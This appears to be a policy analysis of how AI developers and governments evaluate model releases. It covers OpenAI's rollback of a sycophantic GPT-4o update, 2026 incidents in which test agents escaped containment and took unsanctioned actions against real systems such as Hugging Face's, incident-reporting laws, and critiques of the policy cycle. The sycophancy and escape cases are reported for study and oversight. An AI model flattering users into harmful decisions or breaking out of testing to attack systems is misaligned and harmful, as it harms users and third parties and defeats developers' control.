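Developers put most of their effort into checking safeguards. They often learn about harm when a user or a victim notices it, and they rarely study whether a release rule was worth having. OpenAI's reversal of an update in April 2025 is a partial exception, because a bad result led the company to change its rules.

### How OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

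OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before the release gave mixed results:

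- Automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good.
- The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so they were not designed to catch a model that flattered ordinary ones.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some of the expert staff who talked to the model before launch thought it "felt" slightly off, although their main worry was its tone and style.

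OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for some time, but its launch checks did not test for it. The company therefore had to weigh good metrics against a vague unease, and it relied on the metrics.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also just used in training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped nine days before the rollout would probably not have helped either. It measured whether a model could change people's beliefs, but this model mostly agreed with what they already believed.

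OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend. Users complained publicly that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that it had supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday Sam Altman announced that all free users had the old version back and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

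About five days passed from the start of the rollout to the reversal. OpenAI could act this fast because it ran the model on its own computers and still had the earlier version. The fault was also easy to notice in a few minutes of conversation, whereas it might take months to discover that a model gave dangerous medical advice to one user in 100,000.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers' unease. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found that statement "relatively thin", but compared the fuller account OpenAI published on 2 May to a good report on a service outage.

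In the fuller account, OpenAI also promised new release checks. It would let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even if it could not measure them exactly and even if a user trial looked good. It would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had not announced this update, but in future it would announce small updates and list their known limitations.

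This is close to a complete policy cycle. The results of one release exposed a gap in the rule, and OpenAI announced a new rule eight days after the rollout began. But OpenAI evaluated the model's behaviour more than its effects. Neither of its accounts includes an estimate of how many people made a bad decision because ChatGPT had encouraged them. Outsiders also can't easily check whether OpenAI has kept its promise to heed its testers, because the public may not learn of a launch that it blocks.

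### How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

The security incidents of summer 2026 began in testing, so they were not strictly results of a release. But they showed how well developers could contain and monitor their models, and release decisions are based on the assumption that developers can do both.

The disclosures came within about two weeks:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had detected and contained an AI agent inside its systems. Its own AI-based defences had done much of the detection, according to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.
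- **21 July:** OpenAI and Hugging Face said the agent had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, as Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.
- **27 July:** Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction of what the agent had done.
- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. It had found them in a review that it started because of OpenAI's news, according to SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026).
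- **By 31 July:** OpenAI had found that the incident affected more outside organisations than it had first reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)).

Hugging Face's chief executive had suspected for about a week that a leading AI developer was behind the intrusion. *Containment Failure*, in the newsletter defensehub, notes that the early reports did not explain why confirmation took so long. Anthropic's delay was longer. According to the website Braincap, neither Anthropic nor its outside testing partner noticed the company's first incident, which dated from April, for about three months.

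Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar problem. SoftwareSeni's *AI Models Escaped Safety Testing in July 2026* reports that the institute's staff read the logs after 122 runs of a hacking exercise and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and systems, in 10 of the runs (about 8%). The institute at least read its logs, which are of little use as a safeguard if nobody checks them until a competitor is in the news.

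The Institute for Security and Technology had warned of this after running exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants had to respond to an AI system escaping a developer's control. It concluded that developers' monitoring and response lagged well behind what their models could do.

The incidents changed what the companies did next. OpenAI paused some training, added monitoring and began extending its framework. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests, promised to watch its agents' actions more closely and arranged for an outside organisation to review what had happened. Both companies still released more capable models in the first three days of September. The new controls may have justified those releases, but the public cannot tell, because neither company had said beforehand which findings from the investigations would lead it to hold a model back.

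#### The European follow-up

The European Commission's AI Office had also read the companies' voluntary disclosures and judged them insufficient. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as the first test of the new enforcement powers.

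Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in but that companies may not have to report future incidents. One likely difficulty is that much of the Act concerns models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale by the time of the disclosure, but the other model was not, and a future incident might involve only an unreleased model.

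OpenAI's reporting shows the same uncertainty. The company filed one serious incident report that it may not have had to file, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). In September, however, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

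### What companies must report

California, New York and the EU each define what counts as an incident and how soon a company must report it. The table uses SB 53 as California enacted it, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the version of New York's RAISE Act that replaced the original in March 2026, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the EU's code of practice of July 2025, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

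| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | For companies that sign it; the AI Act itself also requires reports |
| **Trigger** | Death or injury after loss of control, or after theft of or tampering with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely | The same | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights |
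| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the company determines, or could reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
| **Recipient** | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, in the 24-hour cases | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
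| **Publication** | Reports are exempt from the public records law; officials produce an anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | The same, with summaries from January 2028 | No duty to publish incident reports |

The triggers for reporting matter more than the deadlines. Both American laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in probably did neither, so only the rule on deception might cover it. OpenAI would have to decide that its models had used deceptive techniques against the company itself and that this made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it could reasonably decide otherwise. SB 53 might not have required a report on one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, whereas a signatory to the EU code must report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five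 days.

The EU code also requires more detail than the California and New York laws. A company has to describe the chain of events and eventually analyse the root cause, including any near misses in the same pattern. It must update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York require the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. Under both laws, a company may amend its first report but does not have to.

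Every reporting deadline depends on the company noticing the incident. A 72-hour limit would not have revealed Anthropic's April incident that month, because the clock would have started only when the company learned enough to recognise it. California and New York also let members of the public report incidents, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* provides a confidential portal for this. Public reporting would help a victim such as Hugging Face, although a victim may not know whose model attacked it.

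New York's rules may become stricter. Its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, although legislators removed an outside audit requirement before passing the law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, predicts that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The more sympathetic *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

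The public will learn less than officials do. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, but as Johnson (2025) pointed out for the news site CalMatters, it will not name the models involved. Some secrecy is sensible, since attackers might learn from a detailed report and companies may be more candid in private. But without names, the summary can't help a hospital choose between two models or let a researcher compare companies with strict and loose release rules, which is one of the few ways to find out whether strict rules work.

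### What companies disclose about misuse and risk

Companies also publish information that no incident law requires, such as threat reports on people they caught misusing their models. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 the company described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024.

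These reports are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, and they help other companies recognise them. They are much weaker evidence about whether safeguards work. A company that reports ten malicious networks using its model may have caught ten of twelve or ten of a thousand. A higher number the next year could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report. Each case is also a mixed result, because monitoring caught someone whom earlier safeguards had let through.

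Anthropic's risk reports are broader and treat incidents as evidence for or against the company's safety argument. Most of that argument concerns what the models might do in future, so a risk report is mainly a forecast. The reports would come closer to policy evaluation if each one compared the previous report's predictions with what happened.

Disclosure also varies between companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (November 2025) recorded that OpenAI had formal incident response plans, with thresholds for alerting senior people and staff on call. It found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. The company may have an unpublished framework, which a reviewer working from public documents could not detect.

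### Can companies judge their own results?

A company that evaluates its own release has an interest in finding that it went well, and events in 2025 and 2026 give this concern some support. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update left out the testers' warnings, and its first account of the Hugging Face incident understated how many organisations were affected. Early mistakes are normal in any investigation, but the AI Office also found both OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures inadequate after the companies had had weeks to improve them.

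Some of the evidence favours the companies. OpenAI eventually revealed that its own testers had sensed a problem. Users could not have discovered this, and it made the company's decision look worse. Anthropic searched for incidents, found three and published them. A company interested only in its reputation might have kept quiet about these things, though it would have risked a leak.

Outsiders missed different things. ChatGPT's users saw the flattery but not the training signal that had produced it. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agent did inside its systems but needed OpenAI to confirm where the agent came from. Stelling and colleagues graded what safety frameworks promise but could not see whether staff follow them. Even an outsider with more access can miss something, as Anthropic's testing partner did. In both of OpenAI's cases, people outside the company helped to reveal the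 harm and people inside it explained the cause, so an evaluation by either group alone would have been much less informative. This supports giving outside reviewers access to logs, test results and staff, as companies have begun to do with embedded evaluators.

More access would mainly help with questions about harm and safeguards. Hardly anyone, inside or outside the developers, is evaluating the release rules themselves. To evaluate Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, for example, someone would have to count how many serious flaws the partners had fixed by the time other developers had similar models, and estimate how many they would have fixed anyway. They would also have to estimate what was lost by everyone who could have used the model but had no access.

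Britain passed its seat-belt law for only three years, which made it hard to avoid studying the law's effects. SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a weaker version of this idea by requiring large developers to review their frameworks every year. A company can meet that requirement by rereading its framework and changing a few definitions, without examining what happened while it was in force.

### Withdrawal, retirement and published weights

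The most drastic response to poor evaluation results is to end the release, which is Lasswell's termination function. For AI models, that can mean withdrawing a model because something is wrong with it or retiring it because a newer one has replaced it.

Withdrawal is technically easy when the developer runs the model. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o update in about a day, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of the government's letter. ChatGPT's users lost little because they got the previous version back, but Fable 5's customers had to do without the model or move their work to a weaker one. A developer that keeps an earlier version ready can therefore justify withdrawing a model on weaker evidence.

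Retiring a model can be surprisingly hard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users who had grown attached to the older model protested. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The protests put OpenAI in an awkward position, since it had learned from the 2025 update that users' approval was an unreliable guide to whether a model was good for them. But the users had the kind of claim that Lasswell's termination function covers, because they had built habits and working methods around GPT-4o and OpenAI removed it with little notice.

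A developer usually still has a model's weights after retiring it. Under the EU code, a company's duty to monitor a model after release ends when it stops making the model available, but it must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. It could therefore bring a retired model back, but it also has to guard a growing number of old models against theft.

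Publishing the weights removes most of these options, because a copy works without any connection to the company that made it. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had posted the files for anyone to download. Meta could ask websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones on people's own computers.

If GPT-4o's weights had been published, OpenAI could not have reversed the update for every user. After that episode, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of open models, "You can't roll these things back." OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, and many probably would have. But each user would have had to choose to switch, and those who most enjoyed the flattery would have had the least reason to. Similarly, if a model helps with cyberattacks, attackers are the users least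 likely to install a safer version.

European law partly accepts this limit. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, bans selling AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. If people get around those precautions, the provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open source. Demanding a recall that nobody can carry out would be pointless. But requiring less of providers after they give up control could reward them for giving it up, unless regulators also require more of them before publication.

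Permanence is also an advantage if a published model turns out to be harmless. Nobody can take the model away from a researcher who depends on it, whereas Fable 5's customers lost their model overnight. But a developer has to decide whether to publish the weights before it knows if the model is harmless, and anything it learns afterwards can change only what it does with the next model.

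## Does the cycle describe how release decisions are really made?

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users followed the policy cycle closely. The withdrawal of Fable 5 did not, because the US government announced its rule three days after the model went on sale. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a framework that fits only some cases of policymaking is worth keeping.

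### Five objections to the cycle

Paul Sabatier and his colleague Hank Jenkins-Smith set out the best-known objections in 1993. Weible and colleagues list them, and Sabatier (2005), in *From Policy Implementation to Policy Change*, explains most of them:

- **No causal account:** The cycle does not identify what moves a policy from one stage to the next.
- **No testable predictions:** Researchers cannot derive from it a claim that evidence might refute.
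- **Inaccurate order:** Evaluations of old programmes affect new agendas, and officials often make policy while trying to carry out a vague law.
- **Top-down bias:** Researchers who use the cycle concentrate on legislators and major statutes, and neglect the people who carry out the rules or live under them.
- **Too narrow a unit:** The cycle follows one policy, but most fields contain many laws and programmes at different stages, which affect one another.

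The problem of the narrow unit was Sabatier's main reason for considering the cycle "fundamentally flawed". He still credited it with dividing a complicated subject into manageable parts and prompting excellent research on some of them, including Kingdon's work on agendas.

The release of GPT-5.6 shows that the cycle doesn't explain causes. It has names for the limited launch and the public one, but gives no reason why they were 13 days apart. To explain the gap, we have to look at political pressure, the government's tests and what had just happened to Anthropic.

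Sabatier wanted to replace the cycle with his theory of advocacy coalitions, in which the core of a policy changes mainly when outside events bring a different coalition to power. The events of 2026 also fit that theory poorly. The Trump administration went from opposing guardrails to approving individual customers, with no election or change of president in between. Mythos Preview might count as the outside event, but Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2016), in *Moving Policy Theory Forward*, object that Sabatier treated such shocks as unpredictable, which leaves the timing unexplained. However, Sabatier designed the theory to explain changes over a decade or more.

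The objection about predictions also holds. A defender of the cycle could classify the withdrawal of Fable 5 as an evaluation of its release, as implementation of export law, or as agenda setting for a future statute. If all three labels fit, no event could count against the cycle. We can make the cycle testable by requiring its stages to happen in order, but then some of the evidence contradicts it.

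### Authority after the launch

Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the weeks before Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026 as "a blur of zigs and zags". President Trump first delayed an order on voluntary reporting, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He then signed a slimmer order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, and ten days later his administration imposed a licence requirement on two models.

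These events match Sabatier's point about officials who make policy while carrying out a law. Congress had passed the export statute in 2018. According to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using a model. In practice he made a new rule while formally implementing existing law.

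The government had earlier tried to control AI models through a published regulation. According to Lawfare, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule briefly put model weights on the export control list, before Trump rescinded the rule. Because it concerned the weights, it would not necessarily have covered customers who used a model remotely.

Policies can also move backwards through the cycle. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The law covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring, not frontier models, but it shows a policy returning from legitimation to formulation without reaching implementation.

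The cycle's order describes decisions inside companies more accurately. Staff usually test a model, managers approve it, and the company launches it and watches what happens. Anthropic's later Mythos-class releases, in September and November, broadly followed this order. The order is least accurate when a government intervenes without a settled procedure.

### How fast are releases and laws?

The cycle also has no timetable. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2015), in *Weaving the Fabric of Public Policies*, report the criticism that it reveals very little about when a stage begins or ends. This is a serious gap for AI, because a new model can come out before a government has finished responding to the last one. Anthropic launched four generations of its Mythos line between April and November 2026, at intervals of 63, 84 and 69 days. Government measures took from three days to more than five years.

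| Measure | Starting point | In effect | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | More than four years, or five including enforcement |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025, when a senator introduced it | 1 January 2026 | About a year |
| US voluntary testing framework | 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview | Early August 2026 | About four months |
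| Export controls on Fable 5 | 9 June 2026, when Anthropic launched the model | 12 June 2026 | Three days |

Where each process starts is partly a matter of choice. The Center for American Progress also dates the federal process from the Mythos announcement, but the testing body behind it was older. California had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, the stronger bill that its governor vetoed. The European Commission's 2021 proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI's best model at the time was GPT-3, and legislators added the duties after ChatGPT made such models famous.

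The US government gained speed largely by leaving out legitimation, the work of winning public approval. California's legislature debated SB 53 for months, but the president signed the June order alone, and one department issued the export letter without consulting the others. Rules made quickly can also disappear quickly. A 2024 federal memorandum required agencies to notify people affected by their use of AI, but its replacement in April 2025 dropped the requirement.

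However, a legislature does not need to pass a new statute for every release, because officials can apply one rule to many models. The difference in speed matters when new models show that the rule itself is wrong. Anthropic revised its definition of the research threshold twice between April and July 2026. If a statute had contained that definition, legislators would have had to amend it twice in the same period.

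Governments could instead slow releases to a pace they can manage, but RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad. That argument is weaker for a two-week delay than for one of several months, and a delay that prevented a serious attack might be worth much more than the lost sales.

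### Many cycles and no single centre

Sabatier's objection about the unit of analysis is the most damaging to the cycle when it is applied to AI. On 1 September 2026, at least seven relevant policies were under way at once. The stages in this table are inferences from what each organisation was doing that day.

| Policy or release | Stage on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | Implementation: launched that day |
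| OpenAI's Astra | Legitimation: OpenAI declared its safeguards sufficient |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Formulation: under revision |
| US testing framework | Implementation, while a new lawsuit sought the documents behind it |
| California's SB 53 | Implementation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, but not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Implementation, with enforcement powers one month old |

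OpenAI was revising its framework partly because of what Astra could do, while using the existing version to decide whether to release Astra. A diagram of either decision alone would not show how the two affected each other.

Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, propose studying a larger unit, the whole sequence of rules that govern a class of AI systems. Their method is to date each rule, record whether it is binding, and identify the later rule that must enforce it. They developed it by interviewing nine members of a state advisory council and analysing 49 documents from 19 states. They designed it mainly for North Carolina's own use of AI, so applying it to model releases extends it beyond its main purpose.

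The extension works well because release rules often depend on other rules. SB 53 relies on companies' frameworks for its details, and the EU's AI Act relies heavily on a code of practice. A promise can also depend on a rule that nobody has written. In 2025 OpenAI promised to work out safeguards for "critical" models later, and Astra reached that level before OpenAI had updated the framework. An analyst who traced this promise would have found the missing rule a year early.

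Release decisions also have no single decision-maker. OpenAI, two White House offices and the Commerce Department's testing body all shaped the launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI and the White House disagreed about who had made the decision.

One alternative is to study policy from the bottom up. Researchers start with the people dealing with a problem, ask whom they work with, and map the network. Sabatier describes a Dutch study of air pollution that used this approach and found that energy policy and the price of alternative fuels affected firms' pollution controls more than the government's pollution programmes did. A similar study of AI might find that a shortage of computing power or a competitor's launch date affected access to a model more than any safety rule.

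Sabatier points out that bottom-up research has its own bias, because it can underestimate the indirect influence of people at the top. For example, OpenAI's staff might have described the limited launch of GPT-5.6 as their own choice, even though the withdrawal of Fable 5 had put pressure on them.

### Is the cycle meant to describe anything?

Peter Bridgman and Glyn Davis, who wrote the best-known Australian guide to policymaking, think critics misunderstand the cycle's purpose. In *What Use is a Policy Cycle?* (2003), they defend it as a first step that helps public servants make sense of their work. Mercer and Ayres (2022) state in *Policy cycle*, an official Australian guide, that the country's eight-stage version "does not claim to describe how policy is made". Officials may skip or repeat stages, but they should notice when they do and understand why.

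In *Public Policy Processes in Australia*, Edwards (2021) draws on her experience as a senior official. When she worked on Australia's child support scheme in the 1980s, political pressure forced the government to backtrack and introduce the scheme in two phases. She still found the stages useful, because colleagues could agree on where they were in the process and what to do next. In her experience, major proposals were less likely to succeed if officials left out a stage, and implementation was the stage they neglected most.

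This testimony is useful because it comes from people who have done the work, but Edwards does not compare the proposals she managed with similar ones that officials developed without the cycle. Hers may have succeeded for other reasons. She also gives much of the credit to timing, since the scheme promised both to reduce child poverty and to save money during a large budget deficit.

Supporters of this defence answer the complaint about inaccurate order by no longer claiming that the cycle describes or explains events. They then have to show that following the stages leads to better decisions. Applying the cycle to AI raises a further difficulty, because Bridgman and Davis present it as a way to turn ideas into recommendations for Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that makes a government's main decisions. Their guide therefore assumes a central body to advise, which a frontier AI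 release may not have.

Howlett and colleagues make a more ambitious defence. They keep the cycle as the overall structure and use rival theories to explain what happens within it. Their version has five streams: Kingdon's problems, policies and politics, plus a process stream for the progress of the decision and a programme stream for the people who carry it out. The streams join and separate as follows:

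1. Problems, proposals and politics come together when an issue reaches the agenda, which starts the process stream.
2. Politics recedes while specialists compare options, then returns when leaders choose one.
3. After the decision, the specialists' policy stream separates and the programme stream joins.
4. The policy stream returns for evaluation.

Advocacy coalitions compete throughout the cycle, for example over how to define the problem or which tools to use. Including them adds the people and motives that Sabatier found missing. It also helps explain the case of GPT-5.6, where the decision became political again just as OpenAI was about to launch the model.

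Howlett and colleagues concede that the cycle cannot explain change by itself, but argue that the rival theories cannot cover the whole process either. Kingdon wrote mainly about agendas, and Sabatier's theory leaves the moment of decision largely unexplained. Their combined model keeps the stages in their usual order, so it does not solve the problem of authority that arrives after a launch. They have also illustrated the model more than they have tested it. They apply an earlier version to Britain's poll tax, a local tax of 1989 to 1993 that helped bring down Margaret Thatcher, but a model with five streams and several coalitions can probably fit most well-known failures after the event.

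### Do Lasswell's functions fit better?

A list of stages can leave out who does the work. Meta's safety framework, for example, divides governance into three stages, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", and Stelling and colleagues marked it down for not giving enough detail about which bodies take part. Lasswell's functions draw attention to who takes part. They also need no fixed order, so they can accommodate a rule that comes after a launch.

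The June release of Fable 5 shows how the cycle's stages differ from Lasswell's functions. Three bodies made general rules, the function Lasswell called prescription. Anthropic wrote the policy under which it approved the model, Congress had passed the export statute, and the Commerce Department added a licence requirement. An analyst using the cycle would have to decide which of these was the legitimation stage, while one using Lasswell's functions can list all three and ask which body had authority over whom.

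The Commerce Department's letter was an act of invocation, the claim that a rule applies to a particular case. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, prompted the letter by raising concerns with the White House. If so, Jassy was engaged in promotion, which means pressing for a decision. The distinction matters because anyone may raise concerns, but a company needs to know who can issue an order in response.

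Appraisal was also divided among Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing body and a House committee. Each examined part of the episode, but none measured whether the withdrawal had prevented any attacks. An analyst who treats evaluation as a single stage, as the cycle does, could easily miss this gap because so much evaluation took place.

The functions therefore describe this release better than the stages do, but they do not explain it any better. Weible and colleagues, who want to revive the functions, acknowledge that they lack a theory of how they affect one another and a method for applying them. Sabatier's complaints about causes and predictions apply to Lasswell's scheme too.

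### What drug trials add

Medicine has a staged process with much firmer rules. In the United States, a company must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing a new drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to stop it. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people and is mainly a test of safety and dose. In Phase 2, researchers look for signs that the drug works, in a group that may include several hundred patients. Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients, often with a comparison group that receives a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA then decides whether the company can sell the drug, and monitoring continues afterwards.

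The cycle has one legitimation stage, whereas the FDA can halt a drug's trials at any phase. Drug researchers must also choose their main measure of success before they see the results, which makes it harder to call a disappointing trial a success. Anthropic published no such measure when it restricted Mythos Preview.

Monitoring after approval is necessary because trials before approval miss some harms. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004, after a longer trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

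The comparison with AI is weakest on misuse. Patients do not try to cause side effects, but much of the danger from a hacking model comes from attackers. A trial among trusted organisations excludes the people most likely to do harm. A small trial is also weak evidence about rare events. If 50 randomly chosen users cause no incident, the upper limit on the risk under a standard statistical rule is about 3 divided by 50, or 6% per user, with 95% confidence. With 3,000 users the limit is still 0.1%, which would be alarming for a service with millions of users.

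A drug stays the same after approval, while a developer can change a model's filters every week. Most of the risk in a drug trial falls on patients who have consented to it, but a hospital whose computers an attacker might target with a model has not consented. Drug development commonly takes around ten years, and a model tested for that long would be obsolete by the end. The part of drug approval that applies best to AI models is having someone other than the seller set the standard in advance.

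### What safety cases add

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require them for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must make the argument, and a regulator must accept it before the installation can operate.

The cycle can show that someone approved a release, but none of its stages covers the reasons that would justify approval. A safety case for Fable 5 might have started with the claim that selling the model to the public would not significantly increase successful cyberattacks. Supporting claims would be that the filters stop dangerous requests and that whatever gets through adds little to what attackers can already do. Amazon's finding would have weakened the claim about filters, while Anthropic's tests of weaker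 models would have supported the claim about added ability. Officials could then have seen what they still needed to check before deciding whether to withdraw the model.

The argument also depends on the stated use. If an operator wants to use a platform for something new, it has to revise the argument. Similarly, a case for giving Mythos to 50 vetted organisations would not justify giving it to everyone.

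Offshore engineers making a safety argument know a good deal about how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has comparable figures for a new AI model. The model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and a general-purpose model has a wide range of possible uses. Anthropic and OpenAI each decide whether to accept their own safety arguments, although outsiders review some of Anthropic's reports.

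Safety cases can fail even in an experienced industry. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with some 30 years of service must be safe. Anthropic's argument about misaligned models also relies partly on experience with earlier models. That experience is relevant, but it is weaker evidence about a more capable model than about another copy of an earlier one.

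## What would a release process built on the cycle look like?

Bridgman and Davis defend the cycle as a guide for officials. No published source sets out the questions such a guide would need for an AI model, so the template below is original. It combines the definitions of the five stages with published proposals for recording and reviewing decisions, and nobody has tested it.

A model goes through the whole cycle each time its developer wants to widen access. From here on, "stage" means a stage of the cycle and "step" means a level of access, such as internal use.

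### The template

| Stage | Question to settle | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Which dangers must this step address? | Model tests, past incidents, results of the previous step | Safety staff, but an outside reviewer can add a danger |
| Formulation | Who gets which functions, with what safeguards, and what result would count as failure? | A comparison of at least two options and a safety case for the chosen one | The release team |
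| Legitimation | Who has the right to accept the remaining risk, and do they accept it? | The safety case, with written objections and replies | One of the three bodies compared below |
| Implementation | Are staff giving access on the approved terms? | Usage logs, vetting records, filter errors | Operations staff, within approved limits |
| Evaluation | Did the step cause harm, did the safeguards work, and was the rule a good one? | Incidents and a checked sample of sessions, compared with the pass marks | Evaluators who did not run the release |

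| Stage | Who may object | What the developer publishes | What sends the decision back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda setting | Anyone, with a written reply | The list of dangers, and reasons for leaving any out | A danger that nobody has examined reopens this stage at any time |
| Formulation | A reviewer whose pay does not depend on the launch | The plan and its pass marks, before the step begins | If tests reveal an unlisted danger, back to agenda setting |
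| Legitimation | Staff, outside experts, groups that bear the risk | The decision, the reasons, a named person and an expiry date | If the approver refuses, back to formulation |
| Implementation | Users whom staff or filters refuse, and employees | Numbers of users and sessions, and changes to safeguards | If staff want to exceed the approved limits, back to legitimation |
| Evaluation | Partners, victims, researchers | Results against every pass mark | If staff broke the plan, back to implementation; if the plan was wrong, back to formulation |

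Publishing the pass marks early matters most, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so before important releases in 2026. Common units would also help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers' differing criteria for acceptable risk as an unsolved problem, one that makes their decisions hard to compare. If every company stated its limits as incidents per 10,000 sessions, readers could at least see which company was stricter.

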